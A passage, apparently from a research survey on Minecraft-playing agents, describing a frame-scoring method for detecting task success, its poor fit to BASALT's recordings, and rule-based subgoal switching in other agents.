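$$s_t = \sum_y \max(0,\, 20 - |\delta(y)|)\; p_t(y)$$

Here $\delta(y)$ is the label's distance from the moment of success, in steps of a twentieth of a second. Frames outside the labelled window add nothing. The program sums the scores over a short period and switches to the next instruction when the total reaches a threshold. Sano and Itoga count a switch as premature if it comes more than a second before success and as an overrun if more than a second after. They use "after" labels because in some tasks the clearest evidence of success appears only once the task is done.

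BASALT's recordings would not suit this method well because they stop when the player presses ESC, so they contain almost no frames from after the ending. The method also needs a definite first moment of success. The crafting, combat, mining and smelting tasks that Sano and Itoga tested have one, but BASALT's task of making a beautiful waterfall does not. Their method can make completion labels less rare, but it does not settle when a vaguely defined task is complete.

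When success can be detected from the game state, designers tend to use a rule, rather than the learned policy, to decide when to move on or stop. For obtaining a diamond, Ryu and colleagues wrote a program that reads the inventory and selects the next subgoal. In the Minecraft tests of *StructAgent* (2026), an episode ends when the agent reaches the required milestone or runs out of steps.

No Minecraft agent since 2022 appears to have a published BASALT score that required it to end its own episodes.
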